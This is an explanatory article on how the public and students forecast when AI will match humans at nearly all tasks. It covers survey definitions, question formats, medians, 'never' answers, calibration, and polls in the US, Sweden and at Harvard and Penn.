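# When the Public and Students Expect AI to Match Humans at Nearly All Tasks, and How Well Calibrated They Are

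## What is being predicted and how such beliefs are measured

An AI timeline is a person's or group's belief about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. The level that attracts the most attention is the ability to do nearly everything people can do. Researchers and polling firms have asked the general public, students, AI researchers, trained forecasters and the staff of an AI company when they expect AI to reach it, and the answers range from a few years away to never. The answers differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because the questions describe different events and allow different kinds of answer.

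In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) used one of the simplest questions. In April 2024 they asked Harvard undergraduates whether they expected AI to be "more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years". Students answered on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and around 40% agreed. The question set a deadline, 2054, but the questionnaire did not define "capable" or "almost all regards". Each student had to decide whether to compare AI with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, and whether to count cooking, nursing and plumbing. Two students who both expected brilliant software and clumsy robots in 2054 could therefore give opposite answers.

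### HLMI, full automation of labour and AGI

Surveys of AI researchers use more precise wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a separate block of questions, they asked about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions leave out work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

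The researchers who answered in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, although the two events should fall close together. Occupations are just bundles of tasks, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the first round of the same survey series, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts noted that HLMI cannot logically come before full automation.

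Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the HLMI and occupation questions differed, but they list some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Only the occupation block first asked respondents about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and had them name one likely to be among the last automated. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or started thinking about what employers would buy instead of what machines could do.

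*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a looser name for AI with broadly human-level ability, and each group that uses it supplies its own definition. One of the more exact versions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, one better than nine in ten colleagues, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. And running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same article describes the bar as "top human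 performance", which is higher. Definitions drift even within a page.)

METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, use a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI and could delay the date when all four conditions are met. It also considers the definition too lax because it doesn't require long independent work or new scientific insight, so a system might satisfy it while being unable to do most remote jobs.

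The same AI system can meet one of these definitions and fail others. Suppose a system takes a patient's history, reads the scans, names the disease and judges whether to operate, all better than almost any surgeon. It costs three times as much as the surgeon's time and cannot perform the operation. If it does equally well in desk jobs, it meets the LEAP definition, because that definition covers only primarily non-physical occupations, which exclude surgery, and the cost is under its limit. The system is not HLMI, because it cannot do the physical tasks of surgery and costs more than a human. It also falls short of full automation of labour, because surgeon is one of the occupations that must be automated. A Harvard student could defend either answer to the question about "almost all regards".

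Much of the difference here is between computer work and physical work, which AI researchers expected AI to be able to do at different times. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the researchers they surveyed gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but thought it would take about 17 years to reach a 50% chance that a machine could wire a new house.

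If the diagnostic system could also operate on patients, and do so cheaply, surgery would be fully automatable. Every surgeon might still keep a job, because hospitals might decline to buy the system, patients might refuse it, or a legislature might forbid it. For single tasks, Grace and colleagues used an even broader definition of feasibility, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore pass before anybody has built the machine. Someone who says that most jobs will survive to 2050 may be predicting what employers and regulators will do, and may agree entirely with a colleague who expects HLMI by 2040.

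### Agreement, dates and probabilities

How researchers draw out a belief (*elicitation*) matters about as much as the definition. Most surveys of timelines ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, name a date, or give a probability.

Agree/disagree questions are quick to answer and easy to report, but they don't measure how likely a respondent thinks an outcome is. A student who is certain that AI will overtake humans by 2030 and one who thinks it slightly more likely than not by 2054 may both tick "agree". Adding "strongly" does not solve this, because it can express confidence or feeling, and "neutral" may mean a considered 50% or no opinion at all. Researchers also can't tell from the answer what a student believes about any other deadline, since a student who disagrees with 30 years might accept 35.

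Asking people for a date shows when they expect the event but not how uncertain they are. Someone who answers "2050" might mean 2048 to 2052, or might be unsurprised by any year this century. Asking "when" also assumes that the event will happen, unless respondents can say that it won't. Asking for a probability by a stated year ("how likely is this by 2050?") does capture uncertainty, but only about that year, and it requires some comfort with numbers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

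The surveys of AI researchers ask each person for three points on a curve of probability over time. Half of the respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, which is called a *10/50/90% forecast*. The other half give the probability that the event will be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In principle, both question formats should produce the same curve.

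In practice, the two formats produce different answers. In 2016, AI Impacts reported that when respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do a surgeon's job, the middle answers were 10, 30 and 50 years. When the question instead asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, the middle answers were 5%, 20% and 50%. The chance of an automatable surgeon by 2066 was therefore 90% in the first format and 50% in the second. A difference caused by a question's wording or format, rather than by differences between respondents, is called a *framing effect*. It appeared again in 2023, when the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and give the two equal weight.

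### What a median includes, and where "never" goes

Reports usually summarize such answers with a median, which can mean two things here. A person's median forecast is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. The phrase "the median expert" often combines the two.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each expert gave a 50th-percentile forecast, with the true share equally likely to fall above or below it, and a 25th-percentile forecast, with a 25% chance that the true share would fall below it. The median forecasts were 18% and 9%, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that AI would assist at least 9% of work hours.

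Grace and colleagues used another calculation for the HLMI date of 2047. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, so that Fᵢ(t) is the chance respondent i gives to HLMI by year t. They then averaged the curves, F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The averaged forecast may not match any one respondent's, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the same data, adds a band that contains the middle half of the individual curves.

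People who answer "never" complicate all of these summaries, and the easiest mistake is to drop them. Suppose five people answer 2035, 2045, 2060, never and never. The median of the three dates is 2045, but the median of all five answers is 2060, because "never" counts as later than any date. If the person who answered 2060 had said "never" instead, the median of all five answers would be "never", while the median of the remaining dates would fall to 2040. Leaving out the "never" answers would then make the forecast earlier even though the group had become more sceptical.

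Grace and colleagues kept such respondents in, recording "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years, and they report that the results did not depend on the size of that number. LEAP's organisers instead asked two questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI comes before 2100, someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% some years later.

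In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff largely the same questions about when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Between 19% and 40% of the adults, depending on the task, chose "never", compared with at most 2% of staff, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

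The analysis excluded adults who answered "don't know." They made up 12–21% of the adults, depending on the question, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Including the "don't know" answers would lower that to between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

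### Calibration, and who has a record

One way to judge whose expectations deserve belief is by their *calibration*, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven should happen. The exact number varies by chance. If 70% is exactly right for every event and the events are independent, six, seven or eight will happen about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the forecaster will look overconfident or underconfident despite having made no error. Judging calibration fairly therefore requires many more than ten forecasts. It also requires stated probabilities, so it can't be done with survey answers such as "somewhat agree".

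HLMI will arrive once or not at all, so a forecast of its date cannot be checked against a set of similar events. If a person gives a 70% chance of HLMI by 2050, either outcome is consistent with that forecast, and the outcome is unknown until HLMI arrives or the deadline passes. Researchers can check the same person's forecasts of nearer events, assuming that short-range skill carries over to longer forecasts. They can also look for contradictions without waiting for the outcome. The format of the surgeon question was assigned at random, so the two halves of the sample should have held similar beliefs. Their answers put the probability for 2066 at 90% and 50%, which cannot both be right. Grace and colleagues count such framing effects as evidence against their respondents' accuracy.

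Superforecasters are the only group that researchers select for a tested forecasting record. According to Murphy and colleagues, most ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Those contests covered geopolitics, mostly over short periods, and 80,000 Hours doubts that the skill extends to radically new events decades away. LEAP compares superforecasters with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies.

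The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the year before. They know the technology but have no particular training in prediction, and they were the 15% who replied. The 1,334 Anthropic employees work with advanced models every day, for a company that profits from high expectations of AI. The Harvard sample had 273 students after a check for careless answers, and computer scientists were somewhat over-represented. The August 2026 figures for the general public come from 10,980 US adults on an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population. As Park notes, weighting cannot supply the views of adults who do not use the internet, and those adults may well have had the least contact with AI.

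## What polls of the general public find

In national polls, the typical answer to how soon AI will match people ranges from two years to never. Some of that variation comes from differences between countries and years, but more seems to come from differences in the questions, since two American polls less than a month apart in 2025 produced opposite results.

### American surveys of 2018 and 2023

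In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Their definition, in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, is easier to meet than the one in surveys of AI researchers. It requires only that machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each, regardless of cost.

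The median estimated chance was 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. People disagreed most about 2028, for which the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 70%. For 2068, three quarters of the sample gave a chance of 70% or more. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious, with medians of 50%, 70% and 73%.

Zhang and Dafoe also averaged the public's answers using the same method used for AI researchers' answers. The public's average probability that AI would match humans at nearly all tasks reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

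They doubted that the lower bar could explain a gap of 35 years, but neither of their reasons is strong. One was that the gap was too large to come from a definition. Yet AI researchers' dates for HLMI and full automation of labour, two nearly equivalent events, lay 69 years apart in 2023. The other was a pilot survey from July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which the median answers were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. GovAI presents the pilot as a test of the researchers' stricter definition, but the wording it prints again sets a low bar, the intelligence of "an average human being". The pilot shows that Americans gave early dates in two samples and under two wordings, but not what they would have said about machines that outperform every worker.

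*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also reports early dates from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a series of polls of US adults. Between May and July 2023, the researchers asked 1,099 people to guess how many years away three milestones were. Respondents could enter a number, say the milestone had already happened, or say it never would. Among those who did not answer "never", the median was two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for artificial superintelligence.

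The questionnaire defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" but none of the three milestones. Anthis and colleagues deliberately kept definitions to a minimum, partly to see how the public understands such terms. That makes the medians hard to read as forecasts. Specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for much the same thing, but the medians for the two terms are three years apart. Superintelligence normally means something well beyond human level, yet it has the same median as human-level AI. Five is also a number people often choose when told to guess. Each median excludes people who answered "never" to that item, so the three figures may describe somewhat different groups. The safest conclusion is that Americans who gave a date in 2023 expected these milestones soon.

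### A Swedish survey in which most said no

A Swedish survey a year later had very different results. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 (25.4%) did. They asked whether AI development would produce machines able to "perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Only the 28.4% who said it would went on to say when.

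| Expected time until AI can do all jobs as well as humans | Share of the 938 who answered |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7% |
| 1–5 years | 4.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

About 13% expected the milestone within ten years. (The paper's discussion gives 12%, but the first three rows of the table add up to 13.1%.) The table does not support the abstract's description of human-level AI as something Swedes projected beyond 20 years. Among those who expected it at all, fewer than a fifth chose the last band, and the median falls in the band of 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. Swedes disagreed mainly about whether AI would ever do every job. Those who thought it would gave fairly similar dates, which were not very far from those Americans gave.

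"Never" is also stronger than what respondents said. They chose the option that AI "will not" lead to such machines, which Fors Connolly and colleagues relabelled. Someone who sees a 30% chance of all-purpose robots by 2060 would reasonably choose that option, since the only alternative was to say that they will come. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the same person could have answered 30%. The milestone was also harder, because "all types of jobs" includes roofing and midwifery, and Fors Connolly and colleagues note that AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about occupations. The low response rate could have skewed the results in either direction.

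People's backgrounds explained almost none of the variation in the dates they chose. The expected date for all jobs had a correlation of 0.08 with education, 0.02 with self-rated knowledge of AI and −0.12 with age, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Older people tended to give slightly earlier dates, but even age would account for under 2% of the variation, and none of the three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only about 266 people named a date, so the survey could easily have missed a real but weak relationship. The correlations also cover only people who had already said yes, so they leave out the larger disagreement between those people and the ones who didn't.

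### Two American polls in one autumn

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that "expert-level AI" would work independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, including original research, medical treatment and running a company's multi-year plans. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

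Very few respondents chose "never" for either expert-level or superhuman AI. In a separate question, 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 15% thought technical limits or government would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the descriptions may have led respondents to expect such systems sooner. The descriptions named companies already working on them and stated that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. However, Bryson Gillette found that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

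The same poll complicates the Swedish result on knowledge. Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they could tell what AI can already do from what it cannot. Among high scorers, 86% expected expert-level AI to be developed, against 59% of low scorers. But a quarter of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert thought that something would prevent expert-level AI, about twice the share among people who claimed only a basic understanding. Self-rated knowledge, which is what the Swedes reported, may therefore be a poor substitute for measured knowledge. The measure is also imperfect, because people score higher when they credit AI with abilities it has, so those who think little of AI tend both to score low and to doubt its future.

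Less than three weeks later, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". 61% called it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, even though two thirds of another national sample that same month expected AI to become far better than the best humans.

### Which answers contradict each other

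The conflict within the Yahoo/YouGov poll seems just as serious at first, because 64% also thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. The percentages don't show how many people gave both answers, but since 61% accepted one statement and 64% accepted the other, at least 61 + 64 − 100 = 25% must have accepted both.

That quarter of the sample did not necessarily contradict itself. A machine could do everything a person can do, but no better, and so match human intelligence without ever surpassing it, though it would be odd for progress to stop there.

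Another pair of predictions from the same list is harder to defend. 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it, so at least 24% predicted both this and that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Both predictions could be true, since people lose control of many things less intelligent than themselves. But the statement gives AI's intellectual advancement as the reason for the loss of control, and few respondents can have had such a subtle position in mind.

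These people may also have used "likely" loosely. Two incompatible outcomes cannot both have a probability above 50%, but someone might call a 40% chance "somewhat likely" and give that answer for both. Most of the people who answered "likely" chose "somewhat likely". Only 22% called it very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 25% called the loss of control very likely. These two groups are small enough that they might not overlap at all, so the published figures don't prove that anyone firmly held two conflicting beliefs.

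Between 53% and 64% of Yahoo/YouGov respondents called each of the five predictions likely, even though some of the predictions are in tension with each other. Survey researchers call this pattern acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The question also had no "not sure" option. When YouGov (2026) included one in questions comparing AI with professionals, between 13% and 25% chose it, depending on the task. Some of the people who told Yahoo/YouGov that a prediction was "somewhat likely" therefore probably had no view.

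In Sweden, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28.4% expected machines that could do all jobs as well as people. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it means that at least 5.5% of respondents expected the first without the second. Again, these answers seem inconsistent but can be reconciled. A superintelligence might outthink everyone but be unable to do physical work, or a respondent might believe that no machine can be a priest or a good nurse, however intelligent it is.

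The Swedes' answers about timing were fairly coherent. Fewer of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years (9.5%) than expected AI to match humans at all jobs by then (13.1%), though more expected superintelligence at some point. Those who dated both events also tended to be early on both or late on both, with a correlation of 0.70. People seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and apply it across questions.

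The clearest contradiction comes from Anthis and colleagues' AIMS survey, which asked about *sentient* AI, meaning AI able to have good and bad experiences. In the spring of 2023, 23.8% of respondents said that AI could never be sentient, but when asked how many years away sentient AI was, only 10.0% said that it would never come. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13.8% of respondents contradicted themselves by ruling out sentient AI in the first answer but not in the second.

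The answer format is the likely cause. The first question allowed "not sure", which 38.0% chose, while the second did not, and most people gave a number. Anthis and colleagues therefore caution against comparing the two directly. Sentience is different from ability, but the median estimates of two and five years for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence also came from questions without a "not sure" option. Some respondents would presumably have chosen it if they could.

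### What Americans expected in 2026

Asking about specific work avoids some of these problems, because most people know what a translator or a surgeon does. Around the start of April 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 US adult citizens how AI compared with people who do various tasks professionally, and then how it would compare in ten years. Each respondent saw a random 15 of the 22 tasks. The table covers ten of the tasks and combines the answers "much better", "somewhat better" and "about equal".

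| Task | AI at least equals professionals now | Will do so in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Predicting the weather | 56% | 58% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Writing novels | 33% | 38% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Conducting therapy | 24% | 28% |
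| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

People expect surprisingly little change over ten years. Averaged over all 22 tasks, the share who think AI matches or outperforms professionals rises from 37% to 41%. Driving has the largest increase, at 12 percentage points. Translation falls by three points, which is within sampling error.

A majority expected AI to equal professionals by 2036 on only five tasks: the first three in the table, personalised recommendations and stock-market prediction. A majority expected it to be worse than professionals on just two, judging court cases and making complex ethical decisions. Neither view had a majority on the remaining tasks. Between 16% and 23% of people were unsure about each task.

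YouGov did not ask whether people expected AI to equal professionals at all 22 tasks, but at most about 25% of Americans can have expected this, because only about that share expected it for ethical decisions. Given this limit, the 13% of Swedes who expected AI to do all jobs within ten years no longer look like outliers.

The Future of Life Institute's finding that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, however, is harder to accept at face value. Its description of such AI included carrying out multi-year business plans without help, so AI would have to be able to run a business before it fit the description. Yet six months later, only 33% of YouGov's respondents thought AI would match professionals at running a business within ten years. The samples and wordings differ, and another 22% of YouGov's respondents were unsure, but it seems that people give earlier dates when asked about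 AI with an impressive label than when asked about the specific work the label covers.

Many Americans think AI can already think at least as well as the average person, a looser standard than matching humans at nearly all tasks. In July 2026 YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 25% about the same and 29% worse. On complex reasoning, 33% put AI ahead of people and 28% put it behind, while on creativity 25% put it ahead and 37% behind. If asked when AI will reach human level, well over half the public might therefore answer that it already has, provided they took "human level" to mean only thinking as well as the average person.

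Anthropic and the polling firm Morning Consult ran the most recent large poll on when people expect AI to match humans, in August 2026. A sizeable minority of US adults answered "never" for every task.

### Change over time, and what the answers leave out

Polls measure changes in opinion more reliably than levels, since any distortion from unchanged wording should affect each round in much the same way. In June 2023 YouGov asked 2,000 US adult citizens how AI would compare with professionals in a decade. Of these, 55% expected it to be better than professionals at translation, 46% at weather prediction and 43% at creating software. By spring 2026 those shares had fallen to 45%, 40% and 37%, even though respondents were then looking ahead to 2036 instead of 2033 and had lived through three years of rapid progress.

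The drop for translation is too large to be sampling error. The questionnaire might explain part of it, since in 2026 YouGov asked about AI's present abilities first, and people who have just rated today's AI may keep their later answers close to that rating. Or the excitement of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, may have worn off.

Polls conflict on whether Americans' opinion of AI's current abilities has risen. Between YouGov's August 2025 and spring 2026 polls, the share who thought AI was better than professionals rose from 42% to 47% for translation and from 29% to 34% for software. The share who thought AI was at least about equal to professionals at software barely changed (53% to 54%), so the shift was mostly among people who had already thought AI about equal. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after two years of becoming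 more favorable. Homework help was the only task on its list for which the share who thought AI outperformed people increased, from 26% to 29%.

The share of people who answer "never" needs to be interpreted as carefully as the dates others give. It was 72% when Swedes had to choose between yes and no, but very low when Bryson Gillette's respondents chose from a list of time ranges, so no single figure can represent the proportion of the public who reject the idea. Shares can still be compared across tasks within one poll, and there they differ clearly, with far more people able to imagine AI overtaking translators than judges.

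Hardly any of these answers can be scored for calibration, because most come without a probability and there is no agreed test for whether AI writes better novels than novelists in 2036. LEAP asks its public sample for probabilities on questions with checkable outcomes. Among the polls described here, Zhang and Dafoe's comes closest to this, with a probability and a deadline of 2028, now two years away. Their median respondent said 54%, which is so near even odds that the outcome will reveal little about how good the forecast was. It will be a stronger test of the quarter of the sample who said 30% or less and the quarter who said 70% or more.

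## What students expect

If AI matches people at nearly all tasks around the middle of this century, today's students will be halfway through their careers. But surveys of students mostly ask about coursework and job prospects. Very few ask when AI will reach a given level of ability, and the most detailed of these comes from Harvard.

### The Harvard survey of April 2024

Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed Harvard undergraduates from 18 to 24 April 2024. The survey was open to all undergraduates and was publicised in an email from the student association that had commissioned it and on the mailing lists of the undergraduate houses. 100 respondents picked at random received $10 gift cards. The final sample was the 273 of 326 respondents who passed an attention check, which paired the statement "While using generative AI, I have been abducted by an alien" with an instruction to choose the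 second option.

These students matched the college in gender and year of study, but the sample had too many students in computer science and other technical subjects and too few in the social sciences. This is probably because people who like technology are more likely to open a survey about AI. Most of the students (85%) said that AI's improvement over the last few years had surprised them.

Around 40% of the students agreed that AI would be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years. About half of the 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning agreed, which implies that about a third of the other 175 did. The 129 men also agreed more than the 133 women.

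Groups this small give imprecise percentages. The usual margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For half of 98 students, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/98) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points, so the true share among students with an AI class could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. The margin is about 7 points for the other 175 students and about 12 points for the difference between the two groups, so the gap of roughly 16 points could plausibly be from 4 to 28 points.

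Hirabayashi and colleagues tested both differences and obtained p = 0.024 for classes and p = 0.002 for gender. The first p-value means that if the two groups held the same views, a difference at least this large would appear in about 2.4% of samples. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result, although these calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of Harvard students when they were volunteers.

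Having too many computer science students in the sample probably changes overall agreement only slightly. In the sample, 36% had taken an AI class. If the true share at Harvard were only 20%, reweighting the sample to match would lower overall agreement from about 40% to 37%. A bigger concern is that students who ignored the email may think differently from those who answered it, whatever they study.

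### Whether AI classes change minds

Some students choose an AI class because they already expect AI to transform their working lives, so higher expectations among students who have taken one may not come from learning about AI. In the same survey, 20% said that generative AI had influenced which courses they took.

This sorting can be strong, as it was in Harvard's first course on AI safety, which began in autumn 2025. The instructor assumed in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that anyone considering the course probably already knew of a significant chance that AI would bring profound changes. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* reports that 274 people filled in an interest form, applicants had to reproduce a research result to get in, and about 70 took the course. Of three students who explained why they had enrolled, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, one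 was already helping to run the university's AI Safety Student Team. A survey of that class on its last day would probably find high expectations of AI even if the lectures had changed nobody's mind. An ordinary machine-learning class presumably draws a more mixed group, but the sorting would work in the same direction.

Gender could also account for part of the gap. Suppose 50% of men and 30% of women agree with the 30-year statement, whether or not they have taken an AI class, and men make up 70% of the students who have taken one and 40% of the rest. Agreement would then be 44% among students who have taken a class and 38% among the others, a gap of 6 points even though the class had no effect. The 70% and 40% are invented, but men outnumber women in many computer science courses. Field of study could contribute to the gap too, since computer science students may expect more of AI after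 using it to write code, whether or not they have taken a class. Hirabayashi and colleagues compared students by class and by gender separately, so we can't tell from their results how much of the class difference would remain among students of the same gender and subject.

Two of the four authors belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One was Nikola Jurković, whose work with the team is also mentioned in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. The same article quotes a student who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried AGI might kill her before she could graduate, which suggests how soon people in such circles can expect AGI. The team's involvement is no reason to distrust the counts, but its members and their friends had an extra reason to answer. They were also probably more likely than most students to have taken an AI class and to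 expect powerful AI soon. If 15 of the 98 fitted that description and all agreed with the statement, agreement among the other 83 would be about 41%, and more than half of the gap would disappear.

A before-and-after survey would show whether the same students changed their predictions of when AI will match humans between the first and last weeks of a course. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports surveys from weeks 1 and 13, but they measured students' confidence in using AI, not their timelines. The paper does not call its results causal because there was no comparison group. Over 13 weeks, a company might release a striking new model that changes everyone's expectations, including those of students who never took the course.

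A shorter interval reduces that problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard immediately before and after an hour-long event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of that risk (or of a similarly severe loss of human power) rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates, at least immediately afterward. But some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and only 13 of the 89 were students. The survey also asked about risk, and a person can become more afraid of advanced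 AI without expecting it sooner.

Random assignment would settle most of these doubts. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked employers for their beliefs about automation, showed expert assessments to a randomly chosen group, and then let everyone revise their answers. A university could similarly fill an oversubscribed course by lottery and, a term later, survey both the applicants who got a place and those who didn't. With 70 places and 274 applicants, though, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, nearly as large as the Harvard gap.

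### A near-repeat at Pennsylvania

In February 2026, students at the University of Pennsylvania responded to almost the same statement, with a deadline of 2056. Causio and Sheoran report in *Perceived Adoption, Calibrated Mistrust, and Career Anxiety* that 57% of 119 respondents expected AI to surpass humans in almost all regards by then.

That is well above Harvard's 40%, but the respondents were very different. Causio and Sheoran recruited theirs in about three hours at an event for students who build things with AI; 72% were men, and 67% had taken a course on AI or machine learning. The Harvard students who had taken such a class are a fairer comparison, and about half of them agreed in 2024. The margins of error are about 9 points at Pennsylvania and 10 at Harvard, so the two figures are too close to tell apart and give no good evidence that students' timelines shortened over those two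 years.

Causio and Sheoran found no significant difference on any question between the 80 students with AI coursework and the 39 without. This is only weak evidence against the Harvard result. With groups that size, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the comparison could easily miss a 16-point gap. The students without coursework had also chosen to spend an evening at an AI builders' event, so they are unlikely to resemble other students who haven't taken an AI class.

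The students who expected AI to surpass humans also tended to trust its answers (a correlation of 0.58) and to say it had changed how they thought about their careers (0.64). Trusting current AI may lead people to expect more of future AI. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, could also inflate correlations like these.

### Regular users who saw no rapid progress

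*New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK use AI. But a 2026 account by an instructor at an American public university suggests that people can use AI regularly without getting the impression that it is advancing quickly.

The instructor teaches courses on global politics, mostly to students with no technical background. These students had used chatbots since soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and relied on them heavily for schoolwork, but had not noticed much improvement. They felt that the models of 2023 could already do most of what they wanted, apart from making images and video. They saw AI as a mature product, like a phone, that companies relaunch with great fanfare every year though the experience of using it changes slowly.

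Yet when the instructor asked whether AI would be able to do a particular thing by a particular year, the same students tended to give fairly early dates. They just denied that this would be fast, or that it would have surprised a visitor from 2019. A survey could therefore put one of these students in either camp, depending on the question. A student who says no when asked whether AI is progressing rapidly may well say yes when asked whether AI will be able to do a given job by 2032.

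Age may be part of the explanation. Three years is a long time to a 20-year-old, and these students were in middle school when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that wrote rambling, often incoherent text. When the instructor had them try it, they conceded that AI had improved since. Those who started using chatbots at school have little memory of studying without them. At Harvard in April 2024, by contrast, the oldest students had spent two years at college before ChatGPT existed, which may help explain why so many of them were surprised.

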